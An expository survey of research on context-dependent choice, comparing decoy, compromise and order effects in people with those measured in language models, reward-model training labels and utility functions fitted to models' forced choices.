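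### Choosing through many small comparisons

In sequential-sampling models of choice, evidence for each option builds up in small, partly random steps until one option is far enough ahead. In *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (2018), the psychologists Takao Noguchi and Neil Stewart propose that each step compares two options on one attribute and gives the winner a point. In their model, people compare similar options more often than dissimilar ones and ignore very small differences.

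A simplified example with invented frequencies shows how this can produce all three effects. A shopper makes 40 comparisons, half on speed and half on battery life. If A and B are the only laptops, each wins 20. If the decoy is added, she might compare A with the decoy 20 times, A with B 10 times and B with the decoy 10 times. A and the decoy are equally fast, so they tie in their 10 comparisons on speed, but A wins all 10 on battery life. A also wins 5 of its 10 comparisons with B, which brings its total to 15. B wins 5 against A and 5 against the decoy, for a total of 10.

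The extreme laptop puts B in the middle, where it resembles both of the others. Suppose she compares B with each of them 16 times and compares the two extremes with each other only 8 times. Every comparison goes to either the faster laptop or the one with the better battery. Each laptop wins half of its comparisons, so B wins 16 and the others win 12 each. With the near-copy of A, she compares each pair as often as she did with the decoy, but the differences between A and its copy are too small to count as wins.

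| Added laptop | Points for A | Points for B | Points for the added laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy (8, 2) | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Extreme laptop (2, 10) | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Near-copy of A (7.9, 4.1) | 5 | 10 | 5 |

These are averages, and the comparisons vary from one occasion to the next, so the laptop that gains points fastest usually wins, but not always. In an earlier study, Noguchi and Stewart recorded people's eye movements as they chose and found that people repeatedly compare pairs of options on single attributes.

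The model is a clear example of a constructed preference, because A has no fixed value and the evidence for it depends on what the shopper compares it with. But she can also compare it with products she remembers, so a shopper who knows the market well could make steadier choices than one who sees only the shelf.

### Disagreement over how common the effect is

In 2014 two groups of researchers questioned whether the attraction effect matters outside the laboratory. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in *The Limits of Attraction* that it may be restricted to products described entirely by numbers, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2. In their studies, the effect typically did not occur when people tasted a drink, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room and only the price was a number. They suggested that tastes and photographs don't support the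 easy comparisons that produce the effect. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 succeeded reliably.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* that they had intended the effect as a test of theories of choice, and that it doesn't need to be common for that purpose. They also wrote that the effect is weaker when people already strongly prefer one of the other two options, or don't notice that the decoy is worse. A photograph, for example, can easily hide the fact that one hotel room is worse than another.

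Both sides can be right, because a single reliable violation of regularity is enough to reject random-utility models as a complete account of choice, but an effect that needs such careful preparation may have little influence on what people buy. Data from real shops suggest that the influence is small. Devine and Otto (2025) examined 3.6 million purchases of wine from British grocery shops and found that worse wines made people more likely to buy the wines they were worse than, but only by about 1%, and that the effect depended on the customer's own history. In a field experiment on a flight-search website, Rafai and colleagues added a third, inferior flight to the two that the site recommended and found no general attraction effect.

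Experiments on language models usually present options as a short list of numbers, which favours the attraction effect. A model that shows the effect in this format may still be unaffected by decoys on a real web page, as people often are.

### Decoys for language models

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested seven early models on frying pans, phones, cars and houses, mainly to find out how instruction tuning affects biases. Each option had a price and a quality rating, and the target was the option that the decoy should help. The researchers calculated the target's share with the decoy minus its share without it. They did this separately for targets that were the more expensive option and targets that were the cheaper one.

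| Model | Change when the target was the expensive option | Change when the target was the cheap option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 (DaVinci-002) | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 (DaVinci-003) | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5 | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +0.24 | −0.03 |

A model that picked at random would choose the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, a change of −0.17. GPT-3's results are close to this. An attraction effect that breaks regularity should produce positive numbers in both columns, but no model has positive numbers in both. Flan-T5 chose the cheaper product more often when a third product was present, whichever product the decoy was meant to favor. These results are evidence that the menu affected the models' choices, but they don't match the human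 pattern.

A hiring task gives better evidence of a human-like effect. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing job, the target candidate might have 3 years' experience of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, or (3, 6), while a rival has (6, 3) and the decoy has (2, 5). The researchers told the models that the two qualifications were equally important. They averaged the results over all six orders of the candidates, with 100 answers from GPT-4 for each order. Adding the decoy raised the target's share of choices for every job with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. Since they counted only increases in the target's own share, these results violate regularity.

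Range normalization predicts the effect in the nursing example. The decoy widens the range of clinical experience from 3 years to 4, which gives the target a score of 1.25 and the rival a score of 1. Valkanova and Yordanov moved the decoy to every possible combination of qualifications and mapped the results to see where else the effect occurs.

The maps look broadly like the human ones. A decoy that was worse than only the target or only the rival helped that candidate, and a third candidate who was worse than both made little difference. When the third candidate was (1, 8), GPT-4 chose the (3, 6) candidate more often, as the compromise effect predicts. GPT-3.5 showed this less clearly. For jobs with academic degrees as qualifications, the effect was strongest when the decoy had the same degree as the target. This includes the mechanical engineering job, where GPT-4 had shown no effect with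 the original decoy. A search over so many positions will produce some effects by chance, but chance alone would not produce such a regular pattern across six jobs and two models.

In GPT-3.5's choices, a decoy also helped the target more if the two had the same gender, although gender was irrelevant to the job. People who rely on similarity to decide what to compare might show the same pattern. The effect persisted when Valkanova and Yordanov added a warning about decoys to the models' instructions.

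Later studies extend the finding to more effects and other settings. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found attraction, compromise and similarity effects in several GPT models, and also repulsion, in which a decoy reduces choices of the option that beats it. Where each effect occurred differed somewhat between the models and people. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025), a language model stood in for drivers choosing between a toll road and a free one in a traffic simulation. Adding an inferior toll road shifted traffic towards the original toll road. This is weaker evidence about the model's own choices, because a model imitating human drivers may be reproducing descriptions of them in its training data.

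*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) credits Kevin Bösch with showing in 2025 that decoys also affect agents that shop by operating web pages. Halimeh and colleagues kept the products the same in their own experiment and changed how the shop presented them. Six models from three companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, bought groceries in a simulated shop that sometimes preselected a product or used social influence to promote one. Both methods swayed the agents. With more reasoning, the agents followed the preselected default less but responded more to social influence. Their stronger response to social influence is not clearly a loss of consistency, because other people's choices can be evidence that a product is good, while preselection is usually weak evidence of quality.

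### Adding labels to a classifier

The most precise measurements come from a task with right answers. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and gives a probability for each label on a list. A bank might use such a model to sort customers' messages by topic. The researchers fixed their plan in advance, sent the model almost 300,000 requests, and measured how adding a third label changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, those odds should stay the same.

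Every kind of added label changed the odds. On the two main sets of messages, the odds typically rose or fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.7, after allowing for random variation between identical requests. Even a label from an unrelated subject had an effect, although it received at most 0.1% of the probability. With 255 labels on the list, most of them from unrelated subjects, the typical change was a factor of about 2.8.

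The direction of the shift resembled the similarity effect. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from the wrong answer, which helped the correct one. The shift was small, equivalent to raising the correct label from 60% to about 62% in a choice between two labels. Rajput and colleagues conclude that they found a similarity effect and not an attraction effect, but their similar labels were not inferior versions of the wrong answer in the way that (8, 2) is an inferior version of (8, 4). A decoy that was inferior in this way might have had a different effect.

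They also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The correct label's average probability had been 66%. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, it should have fallen to 49%, because the wrong answer now counted twice, but it fell only to 64%. The model mostly treated the paraphrase as a substitute for the original wrong answer.

Rajput and colleagues could remove the dependence on the list almost completely by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but the model then chose the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. A list of options shows which distinctions matter, and a model that ignores the list gives up that information. Context-dependence in this task is therefore partly useful. This doesn't carry over directly to preferences, which have no answer key. (Some theorists argue that human context effects can be optimal for similar reasons.)

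### The order of the options

The order of a menu also often affects which product a language model chooses, though it shouldn't affect the choice of a person with a fixed ranking. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a shop page with eight products in two rows of four and shuffled the positions. They used a version of the logistic formula to estimate the effect of each position separately from the effects of price, ratings and other features.

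All three models favoured the top row, but they differed over the columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Eight identical products should each be chosen 12.5% of the time, but the estimates for GPT-4.1 imply that it would choose the one at the top left about 37% of the time and the one at the bottom right about 4%.

Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effects, which persisted when the models received a plain list of product data with no page layout. But the effects changed between versions of a model, more suddenly than people's tastes usually do. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, and the official release favoured the top one.

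*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 models and 30 people chose between pairs of real products on a shopping site. Each person made 50 choices from the same pairs the models saw. For people, viewing a product first made a difference of 4 percentage points, which could have been chance. For the models, the median size of the difference, regardless of direction, was 10 points, and the effect was statistically significant in only four of the 17. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose a product when it saw that product first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to.

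Order mattered much more when Cherep and colleagues gave both products the same rating and price. The median effect rose to 27 points, and 13 of the 17 models had significant effects. Most of these models favoured the product they saw second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's effect rose from 2 points to 47. The researchers did not test people on the matched pairs, so nobody knows how much the human effect would have grown. People may settle ties differently from day to day, while a model that always settles them by position will show a very large order effect.

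An agent with a fixed utility function can settle ties by position, because it likes the tied options equally, but it would not choose a worse option because of its position. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tried to distinguish these two behaviours by having models compare colours and job applicants' CVs. They classified each preference between two options as robust, fragile or indifferent, and found that order could lead models to choose strictly inferior options. Models favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when the options were weaker. With three options, they tended to favour the middle one.

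In the compromise effect, the middle option is the one with moderate quality and price, wherever it appears in the list. Researchers who always list that option second could confuse the compromise effect with an effect of list position, so Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over every order. Rajput and colleagues found that the effects of list position and of the other options can also combine. A label similar to the wrong answer shifted the odds almost twice as much when it came first on the list as when it came last.

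*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' preference for early positions grew stronger as the number of candidates increased, with most models still favoring the early part of a 160-entry list. Reversing the candidates' numbers suggested that the models were responding mainly to list order rather than to low numbers.

Order also affects people's choices, sometimes strongly. Cherep and colleagues cite experiments in which the first of two items had an advantage of around 30%, and others in which later items did better. The largest order effects in models far exceed these, but many do not. On the products shown to both people and models, the typical model was more sensitive to order, though the human figure is uncertain because it comes from only 30 people. Models differ more clearly from people in the direction of the effect, which varies from one model to the next and can change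 when the company updates the model.

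## How context-dependence could enter a trained model

A language model could pick up human context effects from its training text, which contains both people's choices and psychologists' accounts of them. Post-training could add more if raters reward answers that sound like what a sensible person would say. Raters might also pass on their own inconsistency through their labels. But a model could also develop context effects without copying people, because comparing the available options can be a good way to judge them when information is limited. All four explanations could apply to the same model, though they differ on what should make the effects stronger or weaker.

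### Famous questions and newer models

A model can imitate people's choices in two ways. It may learn how people weigh options from the millions of reviews, complaints and requests for advice in its training data. Or the training data may describe a particular experiment, and the model may repeat the answer that most participants gave. That answer would be weak evidence of how the model makes other choices.

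This complicates the most-developed comparison of models across generations. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models sixteen classic questions from psychology, 100 times each. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so all of them are now old:

| Company | Older model | Newer small model | Newer large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
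| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |

(GPT-4o came out after GPT-4, but Bini and colleagues treat it as the smaller version.)

Ten of the questions were about beliefs, such as how much one can learn from a small sample, and had right answers. The other six were about preferences. In one of these, the model is given a hypothetical $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for sure and a 50% chance of another $1,000. It is then given a hypothetical $2,000 instead and chooses between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the sure option leaves it with $1,500 and the gamble with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option when it is a gain and gamble when it is a loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same all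 100 times, while Llama 3 70B always took the sure option.

Bini and colleagues classified each answer as rational, human-like (departing from rationality in the way people usually do) or neither. The table shows how the share of answers in each category differed between models, in percentage points, after allowing for differences between companies.

| Questions and answers | Newer large models compared with older ones | Large models compared with small ones of the same generation |
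|---|---|---|
| Preferences, rational | −23 | −33 |
| Preferences, human-like | +27 | +22 (could be chance) |
| Beliefs, rational | +41 | +24 |
| Beliefs, human-like | −33 | −16 |

The models' answers to preference questions became more human-like as their answers to belief questions became more accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions.

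The result for preferences rests on only six questions. Repeating each one 100 times adds little, because most of the large models gave the same kind of answer nearly every time. None of the six compares choosing with pricing or adds a decoy. Some of the human-like answers don't depend on context. For example, one question tests whether a model avoids gambles with unknown odds, which an agent could do consistently however it was asked. A model that gambled under both wordings of the $1,000 question would also have a stable ranking, but Bini and colleagues count only the sure option as rational.

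Bini and colleagues conjecture that developers' growing use of human feedback may explain the trend in preferences. Better recall of published text could explain both trends. Textbooks that discuss the belief questions usually explain the right answer. For the preference questions, they report what most people chose and often treat it as understandable. A larger model that recalled more of these textbooks would answer the belief questions more accurately and the preference questions more like people do, even without human feedback.

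One of their attempts to remove the biases fits this explanation. They told the models to act as rational investors, summarized Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human choice, and warned the models not to make the same mistakes. On the three questions most closely related to those findings, the rate of rational answers was about 29 points lower than when the models were only told to be rational. Describing the human pattern seems to have made the models reproduce it. But a long prompt might also have distracted them, since a four-step guide to calculating expected utility didn't help either.

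Bini and colleagues also used a task that no textbook contains. They showed six models charts of 1,000 real share prices and asked how much each would invest. People tend to invest more in a share when the most eye-catching movements on its chart are gains. The larger models showed more of this tendency than the smaller ones. However, the small Gemini model invested less in such shares, and on one of the two measures the large one nearly ignored the eye-catching movements. On that measure, only Claude 3 Opus noticeably showed the human tendency.

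### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Comparing finished models can't show where a bias came from, because the models differ in size, training text and post-training. Itzhak and colleagues found in 2023 that biases tended to be stronger in fine-tuned models, which are base models trained further on examples of good answers, than in base models. Fine-tuning could have introduced these biases, or it could have brought out tendencies that the base models already had.

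Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these possibilities by swapping the datasets that developers had used to fine-tune two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. One dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant, and the other, Flan, covers more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples.

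They then measured 32 biases in each model by comparing its answer to a neutral question with its answer to a slanted one. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of a budget the model would allocate, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. Each bias received a score from −1 to 1, which was positive if the model's bias was in the same direction as people's.

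The base model affected bias scores more than the fine-tuning examples did. On a distance measure that combines all 32 scores, two models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and two with different bases were 1.33 apart. The average distance was 1.24 for models fine-tuned on the same examples and 1.28 for models fine-tuned on different ones. Neither factor accounts for most of the variation, since models with the same base were still nearly 90% as far apart as models with different bases.

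The clearest evidence comes from two biases on which the original fine-tuned models had gone in opposite directions:

| Bias | OLMo before and after fine-tuning | T5 before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring a sure outcome too strongly | 0.00, then −0.13 | 0.09, then 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04, then −0.32 | −0.03, then 0.50 |

After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. This reconciles the two studies, because fine-tuning brought out biases that were barely visible before, but their direction depended mainly on the base model.

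These results don't show that the models inherited the biases from human writing, because OLMo and T5 both learned from large collections of text written by people, yet one ended up with the opposite of the human bias. The base models also differ in size and design, and Itzhak and colleagues cannot tell which difference matters. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned also grouped by base model, so the pattern isn't limited to OLMo and T5. The fine-tuning data in these experiments consisted of example answers rather than raters' comparisons between answers, so the experiments don't test Bini and colleagues' conjecture about human feedback.

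### Models that reason and models that chat

Other kinds of post-training can have much larger effects. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the gambles, whether they involved gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. They described each gamble either by its odds or by a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes.

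The models fell into two groups. Models trained to reason at length (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) chose almost like an agent that always maximizes its average winnings, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Changing the order of the gambles or switching from gains to losses hardly affected them. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated with that agent at less than 0.5, and both changes affected them strongly.

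The conversational models' choices also differed considerably from people's. The highest correlation between a leading model's choices and people's was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The switch between gains and losses and the order both affected the conversational models more than they affected people. Much of these models' context-dependence therefore can't be a faithful copy of people's, at least on these gambles. The correlations might be higher on a broader set, because Ge and colleagues chose pairs on which people tend not to maximize their winnings.

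Ge and colleagues also compared open models that have a reasoning version and a conversational version. They estimated how reliably each model chose the gamble it seemed to value more, on a scale capped at 1,000. For gains, the conversational version of Qwen3-30B scored 56 and the reasoning version 726. For losses, the conversational version scored 0.01, which is close to choosing at random, and the reasoning version reached the cap. These estimates are rough, but the other pairs differed in the same direction.

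This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the base model matters more than fine-tuning. For that finding, Itzhak and colleagues swapped two ordinary sets of fine-tuning examples, neither of which trained a model to reason at length. The choice between ordinary sets may matter little even though training a model to reason matters a lot.

Ge and colleagues also tested some of the open models after each stage of post-training. The stage that trained the models on comparisons between better and worse answers had no systematic effect on their choices. This is some evidence against human feedback as the main source of context effects, though the models are small and the study used few gambles. Ge and colleagues suspect that the two versions diverge earlier, when they learn from different example answers.

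Reasoning training may have taught the models to calculate rather than given them steadier preferences. If a gamble states its odds, a model can work out the average winnings for each option and pick the highest. When Ge and colleagues listed past outcomes instead of odds, the reliability score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to below 1 for losses. The leading reasoning models did much better. But there is no such formula for choosing between a quiet flat and a sunny one, so a model that is consistent with gambles may still be inconsistent in choices like this.

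### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

If raters construct their preferences on the spot, the labels that developers use to train a reward model may depend on task details unrelated to the answers.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested raters for choice blindness, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had demonstrated in 2005. In the 2005 study, the researchers asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly switched the photographs and asked people why they had chosen the one in front of them. People noticed only about 13% of the switches at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

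Wu had 50 raters each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of these pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as the rater's choice and asked for a justification. Raters did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 raters objected to none. One rater had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the rater mentioned it, but some raters probably noticed and kept quiet, since 40% showed some sign of awareness during or after the task.

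The 91% doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because the swap came after the rater had chosen, and in ordinary work the software records the original choice. Raters readily justified answers they had rejected, which suggests that many of their preferences were weak, though they may also have forgotten some strong ones. Wu also found that the raters' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

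In a separate experiment, Wu flipped labels in a set of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. For the smaller model, the average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at 33%. But flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy in picking the preferred answer by less than one percentage point.

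The logistic formula explains why the signal can halve while accuracy hardly changes. Suppose the better of two answers wins 90% of honest comparisons, so its score should be 2.2 higher. If Wu flips 20% of the labels at random, the better answer wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons (80% of 90%, plus 20% of 10%). Its lead then falls to 1.05, but it still has the higher score. With enough data, random flips reverse the order only if they affect more than half of the labels.

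Random label flips do not explain human-like preference reversals well. They would make a model less decisive, but would not push it towards choosing the P-bet while pricing the $-bet higher. Wu did not train an assistant on the flipped labels and test it for reversals or decoy effects.

Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage than random ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels for which the answers were closest, the signal was nearly destroyed, while flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it intact. But the experiment exaggerates the harm that real indecision would cause, because Wu reversed every label in the close group, and a rater who can't choose between two close answers would pick the worse one only about half the time.

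For labels to teach a model a human-like context effect, the raters' choices would have to depend on something in the reward model's input. A reward model scores one answer at a time, given the prompt, so it can't represent a preference that a rater has only because a worse answer appeared next to the preferred one. But if a user asks which of three laptops to buy, the list of laptops is part of the prompt. Raters who are susceptible to decoys might reward the assistant for recommending laptop A when the list includes a decoy and laptop B when it doesn't. The reward model could learn that pattern, and the assistant could then learn it from the reward model. An experimenter could check for this by training two assistants on labels from the same raters, one using prompts with decoys and the other using prompts without them.

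Using models as raters would not remove the problem. Wu had 15 models choose between answers and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine nearly always objected. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time when its first reply gave a choice without reasons, compared with under 2% when it included reasons. When Wu instead told models that the other answer was much better, a typical model switched its choice 91% of the time.

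### Learning which option is better, but not how good it is

In relative value learning, an agent learns how an option compares with the alternatives offered alongside it, and loses some information about how good the option was in itself. In one task psychologists use to study this, participants learn about slot machines in four fixed pairs, which pay about $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. They then choose between machines from different pairs, without seeing any more payouts. People often reject the better machine if it was the worse one in its original pair. For example, they might choose the $18 machine over the $21 machine because they had learned to pick the first and avoid the second.

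Animals can do something similar. Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik reported in 2010 that when starlings chose between food sources they had learned about in different settings, their choices depended more on how each source had compared with others in its own setting than on their memory of the source itself. Learning this way makes some sense for an animal that usually meets the same options together, since it only needs to know which one to take.

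In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave five such tasks to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each prompt listed the payouts so far, and one version also included a comparison of the payouts in each round.

The task with the $15 to $36 machines has 16 possible choices between the better machine of one pair and the worse machine of the same or another pair. The better machine of its pair pays more in 10 of these choices. An ideal player would choose it only in those 10, or 62.5% of the time, while a player who had learned only relative values would choose it in all 16.

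| Players | Payouts listed | Payouts listed and compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal player | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Average of the four models | 72% | 93% |
| Gemma 7B, a base model | 61% | 91% |

Across all five tasks, the comparisons made the models better at choosing within the original pairs (82% correct, up from 75%) but worse at choosing between machines from different pairs (73%, down from 77%). Studies of people have found the same tradeoff.

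Hayes and colleagues describe the models' learning with a formula that mixes two scores for each payout:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute score + ω × relative score

The absolute score runs from 0 for the lowest payout so far to 1 for the highest. The relative score is 1 for the better payout in a round and 0 for the worse. The $18 machine has an absolute score of about 0.14 and a relative score of 1, while the $21 machine has scores of 0.29 and 0. When ω, the weight on the relative score, is 0, the $21 machine has the higher value. At 0.13, the average estimate when prompts only listed the payouts, the two machines are almost level. At 0.26, the average when prompts compared the payouts, the $18 machine has a value of 0.37 and the $21 machine only 0.21. A small weight on relative scores can therefore reverse some rankings.

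Gemma 7B had this bias without any post-training, but only when the prompt put the comparisons into words. With the comparisons, 72% of the units in its last hidden layer tracked relative value and 2% tracked absolute value, compared with 3% and 19% without them. A text predictor may simply use whatever the text emphasizes. The four fine-tuned models exceeded the ideal rate on this task even with a plain list, but none of them is a version of Gemma, so the difference may not be due to fine-tuning.

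These models also learned from payouts in a prompt, without any change to their weights, so the experiments don't show that training with rewards creates relative values. It might, because some widely used methods for training reasoning models score each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. This teaches a model which answers to a prompt are better, but not how they compare with answers to other prompts. One could test whether such a model learns relative values, as the starlings did, by training it with this method on fixed pairs of options and then offering it new pairs.

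Similar choices can also have different causes. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), Idan Horowitz and Ori Plonsky had models make repeated choices with feedback. On average, the models showed some of the same biases as people, but they relied much more on the most recent outcomes.

### When a decoy is useful evidence

Learning relative values loses information, but context effects can also come from making the best use of information that is already poor. In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016), Andrew Howes and colleagues consider a person who can't calculate exactly what a gamble is worth, but can usually tell which of two gambles has the better odds and which has the larger prize. They show that her best estimate of one gamble's value can depend on the other gambles on offer.

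In an extreme case, she can see only how the gambles rank on odds and on prize size, and she expects both to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest possible prize. Gamble A has better odds than gamble B but a smaller prize. On average, the higher of two such numbers is 2/3 and the lower is 1/3, so she estimates that each gamble is worth 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22.

She then sees a third gamble, which has worse odds and a smaller prize than A but better odds than B. With three numbers, the averages for the largest, middle and smallest are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A has the best odds and the middle prize, so she estimates its worth at 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.38. B has the worst odds and the largest prize, so she estimates its worth at 1/4 × 3/4, or 0.19. The table also shows what happens if the third gamble instead has a larger prize and worse odds than B.

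| Gambles on offer | A | B | Third gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.22 | 0.22 | |
| A, B and the decoy | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| A, B and the extreme gamble | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

So she shows both the attraction effect and the compromise effect, although she is maximizing expected winnings as well as she can. She learns about A and B by comparing them with the decoy. Its odds fall between theirs, so B's odds are probably a good deal worse than A's. Its prize is smaller than A's, so A's prize is probably not as small as she thought. Her choices violate regularity even though her tastes haven't changed, as with the diner who ordered steak after hearing about the snails.

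In Howes and colleagues' full model, the person also makes a rough calculation of each gamble's worth, and relies more on comparisons when that calculation is less accurate. The effects should therefore shrink as her calculations improve. The reasoning also depends on the third gamble being a fair sample of the gambles she might meet. If an experimenter or a shop has added it on purpose, she is wrong to treat it as evidence about the others.

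Nothing in this argument is specific to people. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds, which are single cells without a brain, a choice of foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which slime moulds avoid. The slime moulds' preferences changed when the researchers added a food of lower quality. Context-dependent preferences can therefore arise without human text, so a language model might not need to learn them from it.

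### How to tell copying from independent origin

A close resemblance to people is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. GPT-4's choices between job candidates, for example, responded to decoys much as people's do. But if people respond to decoys because that helps them to cope with poor information, a model with similar limitations could develop the same response independently. The more useful tests change something that should affect a copied habit and an independent one differently:

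| Test | Expected result if the effect is copied | Expected result if it arose independently |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on text without accounts of choice experiments | The effect weakens, if the model copied it from those accounts | The effect remains |
| Train a network with rewards alone, on options whose value it can't see clearly | No effect | The effect appears, and shrinks as the information improves |
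| Tell the model that a decoy came from a random draw, or that a seller added it | Little difference | Only the randomly drawn decoy has an effect |
| Have the model choose between and price gambles for cash, then gambles for cinema tickets | Fewer reversals with the tickets, as in people | No particular reason for a difference |

The test with filtered text can identify copying from descriptions of experiments, but not from people's everyday choices, which appear throughout the training text. Training a network on rewards alone avoids human data. If that network showed a decoy effect, it would prove only that models can develop one without copying people, and a language model might still have copied the effect from its training text.

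Testing whether an effect shrinks when a model reasons for longer is less informative. Howes and colleagues' account predicts that it will, because reasoning makes the model's estimates more accurate, but reasoning could equally help a model override a habit it had copied. A better test would keep the amount of reasoning fixed and vary the quality of the information, for instance by describing a laptop's battery as "fairly good" in one condition and giving its life in hours in the other.

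The question about the seller distinguishes the explanations most directly, because it leaves the options unchanged and changes only whether the decoy is evidence. Researchers would need to ask people the same question, because if people also ignore decoys that a seller has planted, a model could have copied that behavior along with the decoy effect.

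## How stable the tradeoff rates read from models' choices are

Researchers can estimate how much a model values one outcome relative to another by having it make thousands of forced choices instead of asking it for prices or ratings. They then fit a utility function to the choices and calculate tradeoff rates from it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models from 2023 and 2024. They reported that utility functions fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Later studies partly support the claim that a model's choices are consistent with one another, but give much less support to treating any particular rate as a fixed property of a model.

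### From forced choices to a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, using both orders of the outcomes, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

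The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and used the model's choices to estimate the utilities. They then added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, estimated the utilities again, and repeated the process. They would learn almost nothing from a choice between a kayak and an asteroid strike, but might learn something from a choice between a kayak and a cloud storage account. For the same number of questions, this method predicted choices more accurately than picking pairs at random.

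To estimate the utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, a random-utility model in which the utility of each outcome follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If the kayak has a mean of 1, the storage account has a mean of 0.4, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 80% of the time. If the storage account's spread were 1.2, this would fall to about 68%, although neither mean has changed.

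Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also chose the same outcome more consistently when its position changed. The 94% accuracy reported in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also supports the claim that utilities fit models' choices well.

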